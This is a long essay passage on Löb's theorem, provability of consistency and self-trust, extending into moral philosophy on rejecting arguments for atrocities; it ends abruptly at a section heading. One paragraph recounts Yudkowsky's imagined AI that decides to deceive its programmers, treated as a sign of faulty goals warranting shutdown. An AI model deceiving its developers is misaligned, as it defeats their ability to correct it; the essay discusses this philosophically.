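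Turing conjectured that repeating the soundness schema far enough would prove every true statement of arithmetic, given the right names. The logician Solomon Feferman refuted this in 1962. One way to see why is to apply the argument about PA+1 at every stage. Everything the schema adds follows from PA and true Goldbach-type statements, but some truths of arithmetic do not.

Feferman also showed that Turing's conjecture becomes true if we repeat uniform reflection instead. His proof is difficult and not widely known. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, give simpler ones. One of them works as follows:

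1. For any statement φ, construct a mechanically described ordering that has no infinite descending chain exactly when φ is true.
2. Repeat uniform reflection along this ordering, with one stage for each element and one more at the end. The final system proves that induction works along the ordering.
3. Use that induction to prove φ.

The steps don't require φ to be true. If φ is false, the final system still proves φ, but the ordering has an infinite descending chain. Some stage then relies on an earlier one, which relies on a still earlier one, without end. To know that the sequence legitimately extends PA, one would have to know that the ordering has no such chain, which is equivalent to knowing φ.

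Feferman's proof needed no more than ω^(ω^(ω+1)) stages for any true statement. Pakhomov and colleagues found sharper limits, which depend on how many times a statement alternates between "for every" and "there is". The conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two has the form "for every number there is a larger such pair", so if it is true, some ordering of length ω+1 is enough to prove it. For some true statements of the same form, no ordering of length ω is enough.

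Feferman thought his theorem reveals little about how anyone could come to know arithmetical truths, according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021). He had proved that a single path through the names can lead to all of these truths, but no such path can be defined even by a quite generous kind of definition, so nobody could follow one by rule. The logician Torkel Franzén, who wrote a book on these sequences, called the theorem "a dramatic illustration of the role of intensionality in logic". By intensionality he meant that the result depends on how we describe a system as well as on which system it is.

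### Giving up multiplication

PA+1 and its successors assert the soundness of other systems. Some systems prove their own consistency, in some sense, because they don't meet one of the conditions of Gödel's and Löb's theorems.

The computer scientist Dan Willard built systems of this kind by weakening arithmetic. He used the diagonal lemma to add an axiom stating that no contradiction follows from the system's axioms, including the new axiom itself. Adding such an axiom to PA makes it inconsistent, but Willard showed that his weaker systems remain consistent.

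These systems differ from PA in two ways. First, they can verify that 6 × 7 = 42, but they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. Second, their consistency claim is about proofs by semantic tableaux, in which one assumes that a statement is false and breaks the assumption into parts until every possibility ends in a contradiction.

The tableau method has no rule for getting B from A and A → B. Turning tableau proofs of A and A → B into a tableau proof of B usually takes a lot of rewriting, which may make the result vastly longer. Multiplication reaches large numbers much faster than addition does. Doubling the number 2 ten times gives 2,048, while squaring it ten times gives a number with 309 digits. Without a guarantee that products exist, the system cannot prove that there are numbers large enough to code the longer proofs. Combining, one of the three conditions behind Löb's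 theorem, therefore fails.

Willard also proved that these systems can't be strengthened much. In *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011), he reports that Gödel's theorem applies to his tableau systems if we add the axiom that every two numbers have a product. It still doesn't apply if we add only a version of the rounded multiplication that computers use for very large numbers.

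Other systems keep more arithmetic by asserting a weaker form of their own consistency. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) describes theories that prove only that no contradiction has a proof of a restricted kind whose code lies in a certain initial segment of the numbers. That segment contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, but the theory doesn't prove that it contains every number.

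All these systems assert their own consistency, which is weaker than soundness. Anyone who accepts ordinary multiplication would have to give up a belief about numbers to reason within one of Willard's systems.

### Changing what counts as a proof

Another approach leaves PA unchanged and changes the meaning of "provable". In the 1930s J. Barkley Rosser introduced a modified notion of proof to strengthen Gödel's first theorem. A number is a Rosser proof of a statement if it codes an ordinary proof of the statement and no smaller number codes a proof of the statement's negation.

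PA proves that 0 = 1 has no Rosser proof. Some number k codes PA's first proof that 0 is not 1, and PA can check that no number up to k codes a proof of 0 = 1. Any larger number that coded one would not count as a Rosser proof, because k codes a disproof and is smaller. PA can similarly prove "if 2 + 2 = 5 has a Rosser proof, then 2 + 2 = 5", even though, by Löb's theorem, it cannot prove this for ordinary proofs if it is consistent. Löb's theorem does not apply to Rosser provability, which fails at least one of the three derivability conditions.

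The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck thinks this kind of consistency is too weak to be useful. Heck points out in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019), a post to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, that even a very weak arithmetic proves the Rosser consistency of many inconsistent systems. This happens whenever a system's first proof that 0 is not 1 comes before its first proof that 0 = 1.

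Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, gives a cruder example that defines "provable*" as "provable, and not the statement 0 = 1". If PA is consistent, the provable* statements are exactly the provable ones. PA can prove that 0 = 1 is not provable*, but only because the definition excludes it.

The philosopher Michael Detlefsen argued that the derivability conditions may not be essential to the notion of proof, and that Gödel's second theorem is therefore less of an obstacle than people think. Even if he is right about the conditions, a proof of Rosser consistency does not reassure someone who worries that PA contains a contradiction, because that person wants to know whether any proof of 0 = 1 exists, however large its code.

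### Proving consistency one proof at a time

The logician Sergei Artemov claims that PA does prove its own consistency, using the ordinary notion of proof. He first argued for this in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019). Logicians usually express PA's consistency as the single statement "for every x, C(x)", where C(x) means "x does not code a PA proof of 0 = 1". In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), Artemov treats it as the series C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on. He traces this view to David Hilbert, who in the 1920s hoped to prove the consistency of mathematics by elementary means.

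To prove the whole series, Artemov requires a mechanical procedure that produces a PA proof of C(n) for each n, and a proof in PA that the procedure always works. He calls this pair a selector proof. Proving the members of the series one by one is not enough. Mathematicians use the same pattern when they show that PA proves a general principle for every formula, such as "a statement implies its double negation". They describe how to construct the proof for any formula and see that the construction can't fail.

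Given a PA proof D, Artemov's procedure does the following:

1. Find a number n that is at least as great as the complexity of every formula in D.
2. Construct a truth predicate for formulas up to complexity n. Tarski's theorem rules out a single predicate for all of arithmetic, but PA can define one for each level.
3. Prove in PA that every formula in D is true according to this predicate.
4. Prove in PA that 0 = 1 is not, and conclude that 0 = 1 does not occur in D.

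PA can verify that this procedure works for every D, so it proves "for every x, the procedure produces a proof of C(x)". This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because PA cannot derive "for every x, C(x)" from this. That step would need uniform reflection, as with Goodstein sequences.

The same pattern works for a system built by adding to PA an axiom stating that PA is consistent, then an axiom stating that the resulting system is consistent, and so on through every finite stage. Each proof in the full system uses only finitely many of the added axioms, so it belongs to some stage, and the next axiom states that this stage is consistent. The system can therefore certify each of its proofs individually, but it cannot prove that the system as a whole is consistent.

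Artemov's claim that this is a proof of consistency depends on rejecting the usual formula for consistency. PA's axioms hold for the ordinary numbers, but also for structures with extra "infinite" elements beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. In some of these structures, an infinite element satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1", although it corresponds to no real proof. Artemov concludes that the usual formula is too strong, because it excludes these elements as well as real proofs of 0 = 1. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* agrees with him and finds that his work vindicates Hilbert's programme to some extent.

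Other logicians were not convinced. Chow (2019), in *Forward*, a post to the same mailing list as Heck's, noted that logicians have long known similar results, such as that PA proves the consistency of arbitrarily large fragments of itself. In a second post, Chow argued that the point about infinite elements would apply equally to almost any general statement in arithmetic. His example was the statement that no three whole numbers have cubes that add up to 42, which was an open question until mathematicians found three such numbers later that year. If PA could not prove the statement, some structure would contain infinite elements whose cubes add up to 42. By Artemov's reasoning, the formula would then be too strong to express a claim about ordinary numbers.

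Heck argued that the statement proved in PA holds even for inconsistent systems. If a system with basic arithmetic is consistent, every C(n) is true of it, and the system can prove each one by calculation. If it is inconsistent, it proves everything, including every C(n). A weak fragment of PA can carry out this argument, so it proves that PA with the extra axiom 0 = 1 can prove every C(n) about itself.

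Artemov replied that this was a misunderstanding, because Heck had analysed a notion that Artemov had used in his paper only for comparison and had rejected. Heck answered in another post under the same title that Artemov's only objection to the notion in the paper was that it required assuming PA to be sound.

Artemov (2024) distinguishes proving consistency from merely having a procedure that always produces a proof of C(x), a distinction that bears on Heck's objection. His example is a procedure that first checks whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1. If it does, the procedure derives C(x) from the contradiction, and if not, it proves C(x) by calculation. PA can verify that this always produces a proof of C(x), but Artemov denies that it proves consistency, since in the first case it gives what he calls a fake proof. His own procedure gives a reason why D cannot contain 0 = 1, which is that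 everything in D is true.

Both procedures meet the formal definition, so to reject the fake one we have to judge what a proof means. Artemov (2026) replies in *Provability of Consistency* that his critics rely on such judgements too. They reject Rosser's version of consistency and accept the usual one, but we cannot tell from the formulas alone which version expresses consistency.

That is a fair reply, but the distinction doesn't exclude inconsistent systems. Grobner builds a version of the distinction into a formal definition and extends Artemov's result to ZF, the standard axioms of set theory, and to every system, consistent or not, that extends PA and has a mechanical list of axioms. PA with the extra axiom 0 = 1 qualifies because it proves every statement, including the statement that every finite set of its axioms is consistent.

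Artemov says that the informal argument fails for an inconsistent system. This is correct, since nobody would accept the axiom 0 = 1 as true. But then our prior judgement of the axioms excludes such systems, and the formal proof does not supply that judgement. Artemov himself writes that the value of such a proof depends on how much we trust the system.

A theorem in Gadsby's paper clarifies the formal content of the result. A system T has a selector proof that W is consistent exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". When W is T itself, this becomes "if T is consistent, then T is consistent", which every system proves. Gadsby takes no side on whether Artemov's proof establishes consistency, and notes that selector proofs obtained from this theorem may be fake in Artemov's sense. The theorem also implies that PA has no selector proof that PA plus ¬□(0 = 1) is consistent,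 which Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire had each found in 2019. PA therefore has no selector proof that PA+1 is consistent either.

Artemov's work identifies more exactly what Gödel's theorem forbids. *Non-Compact Proofs* (Artemov, 2025) calls a proof of "for any natural number n, F(n)" compact if the proofs of all the cases use only a finite set of PA's axioms. PA can prove uniform reflection for any finite set of its axioms, so a compact proof of the series C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on would let PA prove the single statement "for any n, C(n)", which the theorem forbids. Artemov's proof is not compact, because proving C(D) for more complex proofs D requires ever more of PA's induction axioms.

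However, the result offers little to a reasoner who wants to trust hypothetical proofs. Grobner notes that selector proofs do not yield □A → A. They certify each proof separately, and anyone who has a particular proof can see from its last line that it does not prove 0 = 1.

### Soundness in second-order arithmetic

All these systems have axioms that a machine can list. In *A classification of incompleteness statements* (2025), Towsner and Walsh asked which versions of Gödel's second theorem still hold for theories with more complex definitions. They worked in second-order arithmetic, whose statements can refer to sets of numbers as well as numbers.

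They considered two classes of statement. A Σ¹₁ statement has the form "there is a set of numbers such that …", and a Π¹₁ statement has the form "for every set of numbers, …". In both, any quantifiers in the rest of the statement range only over numbers. A theory is sound for a class if all its theorems in that class are true. A formula of either class can also define a theory by picking out its axioms.

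This gives eight possible versions of Gödel's theorem, depending on the class for which the theory is sound, the class of its definition, and the class for which it might prove its own soundness. Towsner and Walsh showed that exactly two of them are true of sufficiently strong theories:

- A theory that is sound for Π¹₁ statements and has a Σ¹₁ definition cannot prove its own soundness for Π¹₁ statements.
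- A theory that is sound for Σ¹₁ statements and has a Π¹₁ definition cannot prove its own soundness for Σ¹₁ statements.

Walsh had already proved the first without using any self-referential sentence. So at least in this setting, the limit does not seem to result from using such sentences.

The other six versions are false, because some theories prove their own soundness. The simplest examples use a trick like the machine that tests Goldbach's conjecture. Take a sound theory U, and define T by the rule "a statement is an axiom of T if it is an axiom of U and U is sound for the chosen class". Since U is sound, T has the same axioms as U. T can prove its own soundness by considering two cases. If U is sound for the class, T is the same as U and so is also sound. If U is not, T has no axioms, so it proves only logical truths and is still sound.

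This trick disproves four of the six versions, and the other two need a more elaborate definition. For those two, Towsner and Walsh also proved that if the theory is strong enough, it proves some statement A and also proves that its own definition does not include A. The theory has another definition of the same class, and under that definition it proves its own unsoundness.

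## The thought experiment of a proved atrocity

In the 2023 LessWrong thread on Löb's theorem, a commenter tested the idea of trusting one's own proofs in advance by imagining a proof of a conclusion that nobody would welcome. Such trust seems harmless when the imagined conclusions are ordinary.

Thoth Hermes, who had started the thread, claimed to be a reasoner at least as powerful as PA and considered themselves sound, by which they seem to have meant reliable enough to believe their own conclusions. They wrote that Löb's theorem was "compelling enough to trust", and they read it as allowing us to trust PA and stronger systems too. The commenter asked whether eating babies would be morally required if Thoth Hermes could "prove" that it was. The commenter added that PA trusts only the proofs it actually has, not hypothetical ones.

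Thoth Hermes answered no, because they could not prove that eating babies was required without first thinking it was. The commenter then asked about a case where Thoth Hermes *experienced* a proof. Thoth Hermes replied that experiencing a proof means going through whatever leads one to conclude that something is true, and that anyone firmly against eating babies already has ample proof to the contrary. They said a world where both views seemed correct would be inconsistent. In the actual world, they thought, our sense that eating babies is very wrong means that someone could construct a proof of this.

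Many people would probably say something similar. A later comment in the thread took the "no" as a sign that Thoth Hermes saw the difference between trusting a proof in hand and trusting every future proof. That sign is doubtful, because Thoth Hermes's reason was that there could be no such proof, which is another form of the same trust.

### Why "there could be no such proof" is self-trust

Let A be the statement "the atrocity is required", and let □A mean that the reasoner can prove A using anything it accepts, including its trust in itself. Suppose the reasoner meets the conditions of Löb's theorem and can prove □A → A. The theorem then implies that it can prove that the atrocity is required.

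The reasoner derives A, the claim that the atrocity is required, using the self-referential sentence from Löb's proof. Here that sentence becomes "if I can prove this sentence, the atrocity is required". Because the reasoner trusts proofs of A, it can prove this sentence, and A follows.

This derivation has no moral premise. If A were "the atrocity is forbidden", the same steps would prove that, and the reasoner would reach the right answer without a good reason for it.

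Most reasoners who hear the commenter's question will already have concluded that A is false. For a reasoner who has proved not-A, these claims are all equivalent:

- □A → A: if I can prove that the atrocity is required, then it is.
- ¬□A: I cannot prove that the atrocity is required.
- ¬□(0 = 1): I am consistent.

Given not-A, □A → A implies ¬□A, because a proof of A would make A true. ¬□A implies consistency, because an inconsistent reasoner can prove everything, including A. Consistency implies ¬□A, because the reasoner can verify that it has proved not-A, and a proof of A would give it a contradiction. ¬□A implies □A → A, because a conditional is true whenever its first half is false. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent reasoner of this sort can't prove that it is consistent, so it can't prove ¬□A or □A → A either.

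For this reasoner, answering the commenter with "I would trust the proof" is equivalent to answering "there could be no such proof", although the two sound like opposites. Adding that a proof of the opposite must exist, as Thoth Hermes did, doesn't help, because a proof of not-A rules out a proof of A only if the reasoner is consistent, and its consistency is in doubt.

The reasoner can prove "If I can prove A, A is still false", which follows from not-A. It can also prove "If I can prove A, I am inconsistent", because it has already proved not-A. So it can recognise in advance that a proof of the atrocity would reveal an inconsistency in its reasoning, although it cannot guarantee that its reasoning is consistent.

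In English, the question "if you proved it, would it be required?" is about an imagined situation, and someone can answer no while accepting the material conditional □A → A. That may be all Thoth Hermes meant by "no". But Löb's theorem requires only this weaker conditional, which follows from "I could not prove it".

### What "if I proved it" could mean

The two sides in the thread were also using the word "proof" differently. "If I proved that the atrocity is required, it would be required" has at least three readings:

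- If there is a valid proof of A from true premises, then A.
- If there is a proof of A from premises that I accept, then A.
- If I have the experience of following a proof of A and finding it correct, then A.

Anyone can accept the conditional about true premises, because a valid proof cannot lead from truths to a falsehood. *Proofs, Implications, and Models* gives the example that if all kittens are little and everything little is innocent, then all kittens are innocent. This implication holds whether or not any kitten is innocent. If Thoth Hermes meant "establish" by "prove", they were correct that nobody can prove a false moral claim. But the conditional doesn't help someone who has an argument for the atrocity and wants to know whether to believe it. To use it, they would need to know that the premises are true. If they are sure that A is false, they will conclude that the argument is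 invalid or has a false premise.

The conditional about premises I accept has the form □A → A, so Löb's theorem applies to it. Whether it is safe depends on what "premises I accept" means. If the phrase means a fixed list, such as moral principles a person wrote down last year, that person can examine the list now and may find good reasons to trust what follows from it. PA+1 trusts PA in this way. If the phrase means everything the person accepts, including this conditional, then a reasoner of the kind Löb's theorem describes can prove the conditional only for conclusions it can already prove.

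The conditional about experience is a claim about psychology. It may hold most of the time, but it has exceptions. A well-known false proof that 1 = 2 depends on dividing by zero, and people often follow every line before they notice. In a comment under his blog post *Incompleteness ex machina*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he is already so confident that e + π is irrational that seeing a proof would hardly make him more so, since the proof might contain an undiscovered error. That possibility matters even more when the proof is for something one is almost certain is false.

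Thoth Hermes defines experiencing a proof to include being convinced by it. The commenter's question then becomes whether being convinced that eating babies is required would make it required, and it would not. A world where both views seem correct to someone would still be consistent, even though that person's beliefs would conflict.

### Using the conclusion against the premises

Suppose someone presents an argument for the atrocity and nobody can find a mistake in it. A valid argument shows only that one can't consistently accept all its premises and reject its conclusion, which leaves open whether to reject a premise or accept the conclusion.

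Philosophers often associate the decision to keep rejecting the conclusion with G. E. Moore. In lectures in 1910 and 1911, Moore agreed that some of David Hume's principles imply that nobody can know that a particular pencil exists. But he argued that he did know the pencil existed, so at least one of those principles had to be false. Both arguments are valid, and Moore thought the choice between them depends on whether we are more certain of the principles or of the pencil's existence.

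Someone can therefore be more certain that the atrocity is wrong than that every premise of a clever argument for it is true. They can reject the argument without knowing which premise is false. Readers of the *Cartoon Guide* were entitled to reject its proof that 2 = 1 before anyone had found the bad step, and even afterwards they disagreed about where it was.

Mathematicians reason in this way about their own axioms. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege to show that a contradiction followed from the axioms Frege had used as a foundation for arithmetic. Rather than accept the contradiction, Frege tried to repair the axiom responsible, and he eventually gave up the project. But a strange conclusion isn't always a reason to reject the premises. In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used the axiom of choice to prove that a solid ball can be divided into finitely many pieces and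 reassembled into two balls, each the same size as the original. Most mathematicians accept the result and keep the axiom.

A hypothetical conclusion can also count against a premise. *By Which It May Be Judged* describes the standard atheist reply to the view that God's commands make actions good, which is to ask whether it would be good to slaughter babies if God said to. The reply doesn't require anyone to think God has said so, because the view covers any command God might give, and one unacceptable possibility is enough to refute it. The commenter's question is a similar objection to a promise to believe whatever one might prove.

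PA has no equivalent of Moore's response, because none of its rules removes an axiom. A reasoner can reject a premise because of what follows from it only if it can change the system it reasons in.

### Abraham and the voice

In the Book of Genesis, Abraham prepares to commit an atrocity because he thinks it is required. God tells him to sacrifice his son, and Abraham has the knife in his hand before God stops him. *Three Perspectives on Abraham’s Defense against Kant’s Charge of Immoral Conduct* (Palmquist and Rudisill, 2009) quotes Immanuel Kant's response to the story. Kant held that nobody could ever know that a voice was God's, but that a person can sometimes be sure it is not. If the voice commands something contrary to the moral law, "he must consider it an illusion", however majestic it seems.

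To explain the first part of this, they imagine someone standing between railway tracks that run for a thousand miles, and then between tracks that never end. In both cases the rails seem to meet in the distance, so the person can't tell by looking which tracks are infinite. For the same reason, Kant thought no experience could be so overwhelming that it had to come from God. Similarly, a strong feeling that a proof is correct does not show that it is, since people have the same feeling about bad proofs.

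Kant made a similar argument about an inquisitor who puts a heretic to death. The inquisitor can be certain that it is wrong to kill someone for their faith, but his belief that God wants him to do it depends on texts and interpretations that could be mistaken. Kant thought Abraham should have replied that he was certain he ought not to kill his son, but not certain that the voice was God's. The Jewish Theological Seminary's *What Did Abraham Actually Know?* emphasises that this objection is about knowledge. If God really spoke to Abraham, obeying might in theory have been appropriate, but Abraham could not be certain that he had received or understood God's words accurately.

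Palmquist and Rudisill disagree with Kant about Abraham. They imagine a trial in which Kant prosecutes and they defend Abraham before a jury of ordinary, conscientious people. They hope to win an acquittal by Kant's own principles, using what the scriptures of three religions report about Abraham's character and motives. But they accept that "God told me to do it" is no defence, and they refuse to argue that Abraham was a special case, so their disagreement with Kant doesn't undermine his rule about voices.

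The rule is harder to apply to proofs than to voices, though. Kant could use reason to overrule the voice Abraham heard because he thought we know the moral law through reason, while the voice came through the senses. An apparent proof that an atrocity is required would rest on reason too. Kant's confidence in his own moral reasoning also led him to argue, in a 1797 essay, that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. Many readers find this conclusion monstrous and respond as Moore did to Hume, by deciding that some premise of Kant's must be false.

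### Refusing before the argument begins

Elizabeth Anscombe thought that some conclusions should not even be considered. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), she criticised English moral philosophers for holding that it could be right to have an innocent person judicially executed if the consequences were good enough. If someone really thinks in advance that this is an open question, she wrote, "I do not want to argue with him; he shows a corrupt mind." But she called someone who considers it only when the situation arises a normally tempted human being.

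Anscombe also distrusted philosophers' examples, such as one in which a government must execute an innocent man or face a nuclear war. She pointed out that the example assumes there are only two options, when nobody can know in advance that there will be no chance to stall or to arrange the man's escape. This objection is more useful than the remark about corruption because it identifies a premise that is likely to be false, namely that the atrocity is the only alternative to disaster.

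A judgement about someone's character doesn't show that their argument is wrong. A person can also examine an argument for an atrocity without treating the atrocity as an open question, just as readers looked for the mistake in the proof that 2 = 1 without wondering whether 2 might equal 1. Anscombe's remark applies only to people who would be willing to commit the atrocity if they found no mistake in the argument.

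Yudkowsky's *Ethical Injunctions* (2008) gave a different reason for refusing in advance. It proposed an absolute rule against murdering innocent people who have helped you, "even if it's the right thing to do", because anyone who concludes that such a murder is right has probably reasoned badly. "Right" here means what one's reasoning has concluded is right, which resolves the apparent paradox. Yudkowsky compared acting on such a conclusion to buying a lottery ticket, which isn't justified even though some ticket will win, because nobody can know which one.

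He had two kinds of situation in mind. In one, human motives distort the reasoning, as when people decide they should rob a bank for the greater good. In the other, a type of action has repeatedly gone disastrously wrong for reasons the people who chose it had not considered. His main example was deliberate self-deception. Someone who no longer knows the truth can't estimate how much harm the false belief may do.

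Yudkowsky first explained the idea with an imagined artificial intelligence whose programmers are still developing its goals. If it ever decides that it should deceive them, its goals are most likely faulty. It should therefore shut down automatically, without reconsidering, because any reconsideration would rely on the same faulty goals. This resembles the conditional that a reasoner can prove about itself, "if I can prove A, I am inconsistent". But a formal system would continue deriving theorems after the contradiction, whereas Yudkowsky wanted the machine to stop.

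One objection is that a reasoner who knows about these dangers can take them into account and calculate again. Yudkowsky answered that reasoning about one's own reasoning can be corrupted too. His answer is strong if the same fault affects both calculations, as in the machine with bad goals, but weaker if an otherwise sensible person's argument has one bad premise, which a second look might well find. The refusal could also result from a fault. Yudkowsky advised people not to wait for a strong temptation before asking whether they are wiser than their ethics. That gives some reason to prefer the earlier judgement, but only if the earlier self was thinking more clearly.

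Yudkowsky's essay also contains a hard case for his own rule. During the Second World War, Knut Haukelid and his companions boarded a Norwegian ferry to sink it because it was carrying heavy water for the German nuclear programme. A watchman found them, believed they were fleeing the Gestapo, and let them stay. Haukelid thought of warning him but decided it might endanger the mission, so he only thanked him and shook his hand. Eighteen people died when the ferry sank. Yudkowsky doubted that Germany would have built a bomb anyway, but he could not criticise what Haukelid did. Later he doubted whether he could endorse any injunction that holds in every possible state of knowledge.

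### When certainty becomes dogmatism

If people may reject an argument because they already know that its conclusion is false, it is hard to see how any argument could ever correct them. Saul Kripke turned this worry into a paradox in a 1972 lecture, which became widely known through Gilbert Harman's book *Thought* the following year. Suppose I know that the atrocity is wrong. Then:

1. Any evidence that it is not wrong is evidence for something false, so it is misleading.
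2. I know this, because I can work it out from what I know.
3. I should ignore evidence that I know to be misleading.
4. So I should ignore all future evidence that the atrocity is not wrong.

The argument applies equally to the date of a meeting or the location of my keys, so it seems to justify ignoring all evidence against anything one knows.

Harman replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. I may know today that the meeting is on Tuesday, and so know that any evidence for Wednesday would be misleading. But if three colleagues tell me tomorrow that it is on Wednesday, I may no longer know that it is on Tuesday, and then I have no grounds for dismissing what they say. Kripke's argument depends on my still having today's knowledge when the evidence arrives.

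Roy Sorensen developed this reply in 1988 with the idea of junk knowledge, which is knowledge of a conditional that one cannot use. I may know that if there is evidence that the meeting is on Wednesday, that evidence is misleading, but only because I think the meeting is on Tuesday. Finding such evidence could undermine my reason for accepting the conditional.

The statement "if I can prove A, then A" is junk in this sense when people accept it only because they are sure they will never prove A. If they then found what looked like a proof, they should doubt that they were right about never finding one, rather than conclude that the atrocity is required. "If I find a proof of A, it contains a mistake" also rests on a belief, namely that A is false, but it remains usable as long as that belief is still more credible than the proof's premises and steps after they have seen the proof. A few pages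 of subtle argument would probably not weaken the belief that eating babies is wrong very much, whereas the word of three colleagues easily outweighs a vague memory of a date.

Harman's reply therefore permits a firm refusal but not a permanent one. Kripke himself allowed that it can be reasonable to ignore a whole body of argument, such as the case for astrology. But that policy makes sense because of what we know about astrology. Being sure of something doesn't by itself justify ignoring everything said against it.

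### Whether refusal would have blocked moral reform

People in the past were certain of moral views that now seem terrible, and many of them would have treated a good argument for reform as a trick. In 1792 Mary Wollstonecraft published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*. The philosopher Thomas Taylor answered that year with a parody, *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*, in which he used similar reasoning to argue that animals have rights too. He was using Moore's move against women's rights, because he thought this conclusion so absurd that it discredited the reasoning. Many philosophers now defend that conclusion.

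One possible reply comes from Yudkowsky's observation that people who think they have outgrown their ethics nearly always argue for less strictness rather than more. He had found that he needed to make his own ethics stricter than what he was taught. The abolition of slavery added a prohibition, so a rule against accepting arguments for killing or enslaving people would not have blocked it. But some reforms relaxed prohibitions, such as those on homosexuality or lending at interest. The rule can allow these reforms if it covers only arguments for seriously harming someone against their will. It would still not settle who counts as someone, which is what Taylor and today's defenders of animals disagree about.

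Another reply is that reformers have often used Moore's move themselves. Defenders of slavery had elaborate arguments from scripture, Aristotle and economics. In 1787 Josiah Wedgwood's pottery began producing a medallion showing a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" Reformers used it to appeal to a judgement about the man without answering those arguments one by one, because people could find that judgement more certain than any premise used to justify his condition.

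Someone can refuse to act on an argument for an atrocity while continuing to discuss it, publish it and look for its mistake. If the argument were correct, other people would have time to confirm it. Reformers usually had to spend many years persuading others, so a rule against acting alone on a startling proof would have hindered them little. Delay harms people when the existing practice is itself the atrocity, as slavery was, but the abolitionists' case did not depend on a long proof that only its author had checked.

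A mistaken person could also claim to pass any test these replies offer. Taylor was sure that animals have no rights, and a slaveholder could be sure that slavery was just. Rejecting an argument only because you are certain its conclusion is false is as much self-endorsement as believing a conclusion must be true because you proved it. Someone who refuses to eat babies has a better reason, because they can point to the harm to the baby. A slaveholder who considered what slavery did to the enslaved could not be equally reassured unless he ignored much of what he saw.

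### How far moral reasoning resembles a formal system

The derivation from □A → A to A applies to a reasoner with fixed premises and mechanical rules. Baruch Spinoza came about as close to reasoning this way in moral philosophy as anyone has. His *Ethics* (1677) sets out definitions, axioms and numbered propositions in Euclid's style. In a note to one of the propositions, he concludes that the law against slaughtering animals rests on superstition and unmanly compassion rather than sound reason. He did not deny that animals have feelings. Readers who find this callous seldom feel that the surrounding proofs oblige them to accept it. They re-examine the axioms and definitions, which were never as secure as Euclid's, or question whether the conclusion follows.

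Most moral reasoning is even less like PA. Adding axioms to PA never removes a theorem, but a new fact can overturn a moral conclusion without showing that any earlier premise was false. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates describes a man who borrows weapons from a friend. We conclude that the man ought to return them, but withdraw that conclusion when we learn that the friend has gone mad. W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that we have several basic duties, including keeping promises and not harming people, and that no general rule determines which one prevails when they conflict. If Ross was right, nobody could check a moral proof mechanically, because some of its steps would be judgements about a particular case.

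People also revise their moral principles to fit their judgements about particular cases, and their judgements to fit their principles. John Rawls called the goal of this process reflective equilibrium, in which a person's principles and considered judgements agree. Someone who reasons this way has no fixed list of axioms for □A to refer to. They can say "I doubt that I would ever accept an argument for this, and if I did, I hope that someone would stop me." This is a prediction and a precaution, and Löb's theorem does not rule it out.

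The thought experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary people contradict themselves when they trust their moral judgement. The theorem would apply directly to someone who worked only from a written moral code, however humane, if the code had mechanical rules and enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs.

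## Minds that approve of their own reasoning

People who keep adjusting their principles and judgements until the two agree will come to approve of how they think. Yudkowsky calls this state reflective coherence. In August 2008 he argued that reaching it does not show that someone is right, because a thoroughly mistaken mind could reach it too.

### Five maps of a city

Yudkowsky used an example about street maps to show that consistency is necessary for accuracy but doesn't guarantee it. If five people walk around a city separately and each draws a map, the maps will mostly agree, because there is only one city. But if someone stays at home with the blinds closed, draws a map from imagination and makes four copies, the five maps will agree perfectly and be useless for finding a street.

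The surveyors' agreement is evidence because they worked separately. If each has a one in ten chance of putting a bridge in the wrong place, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five get it wrong is one in 100,000. If four of them copy the fifth, the chance is one in ten. Someone who finds that their beliefs fit together therefore needs to know whether those beliefs came from separate sources.

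Yudkowsky's other example concerns induction, the practice of expecting past regularities to continue. He imagined anti-inductors, who think that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. Their predictions keep failing. When asked why they still use the method, they answer that it has never worked before, which by their reasoning means it will probably work next time. Everyone else trusts induction because it has worked before, so both groups approve of their own method by applying it to itself.

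Expecting a pattern to reverse is sometimes correct. *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (Yudkowsky, July 2008) describes an urn from which someone has drawn 3 red balls and 6 white ones. If every draw has the same unknown chance of being red, and all values of that chance were equally likely at the start, the next ball is red with probability 4/11. If the urn began with 10 red and 10 white balls and nobody puts any back, 7 of the remaining 11 are red, so the probability is 7/11. In the second case each white ball drawn makes red more likely, and anti-inductors treat the whole world this way. The same rules of probability apply in both cases and do not determine which assumption to start from.

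Yudkowsky did not claim to have an argument that would convert them. He thought that reflection helps a mind that starts out roughly right, and he wrote that humans had received "an epistemic gift". People instinctively prefer simple explanations, and at first this made a thunder god seem a simpler explanation of lightning than a set of equations. They corrected this using the same instinct and what they had learned about the universe. A mind that was wrong about everything would have nothing to make such corrections with.

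He admitted that this is circular, since he uses the gift to judge that he has it. In the July post he defended the circle by distinguishing between declaring an assumption beyond question and continuing to question it with all the intelligence one has, even though that intelligence depends on the assumption. He saw no alternative to the second, because even a decision to trust a computer instead of his brain would be made by his brain.

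Yudkowsky did not accept every circular justification. Suppose a sheet of paper says that everything on it is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. If believing the sheet taught people about helium, they could learn facts about the world without observing it. The sheet's first statement plays the same role as the axioms added in Self-PA. Yudkowsky thought trust in the human brain was different, because natural selection explains how the brain could have come to work. Selection would quickly have eliminated creatures with anti-inductive instincts. This argument is also circular, because he knows about natural selection through induction. He conceded that a person determined to trust a slip of paper reading "Trust me" could call that a reflective loop too, and he relied on common sense to tell the difference.

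### Prime heaps and eaten children

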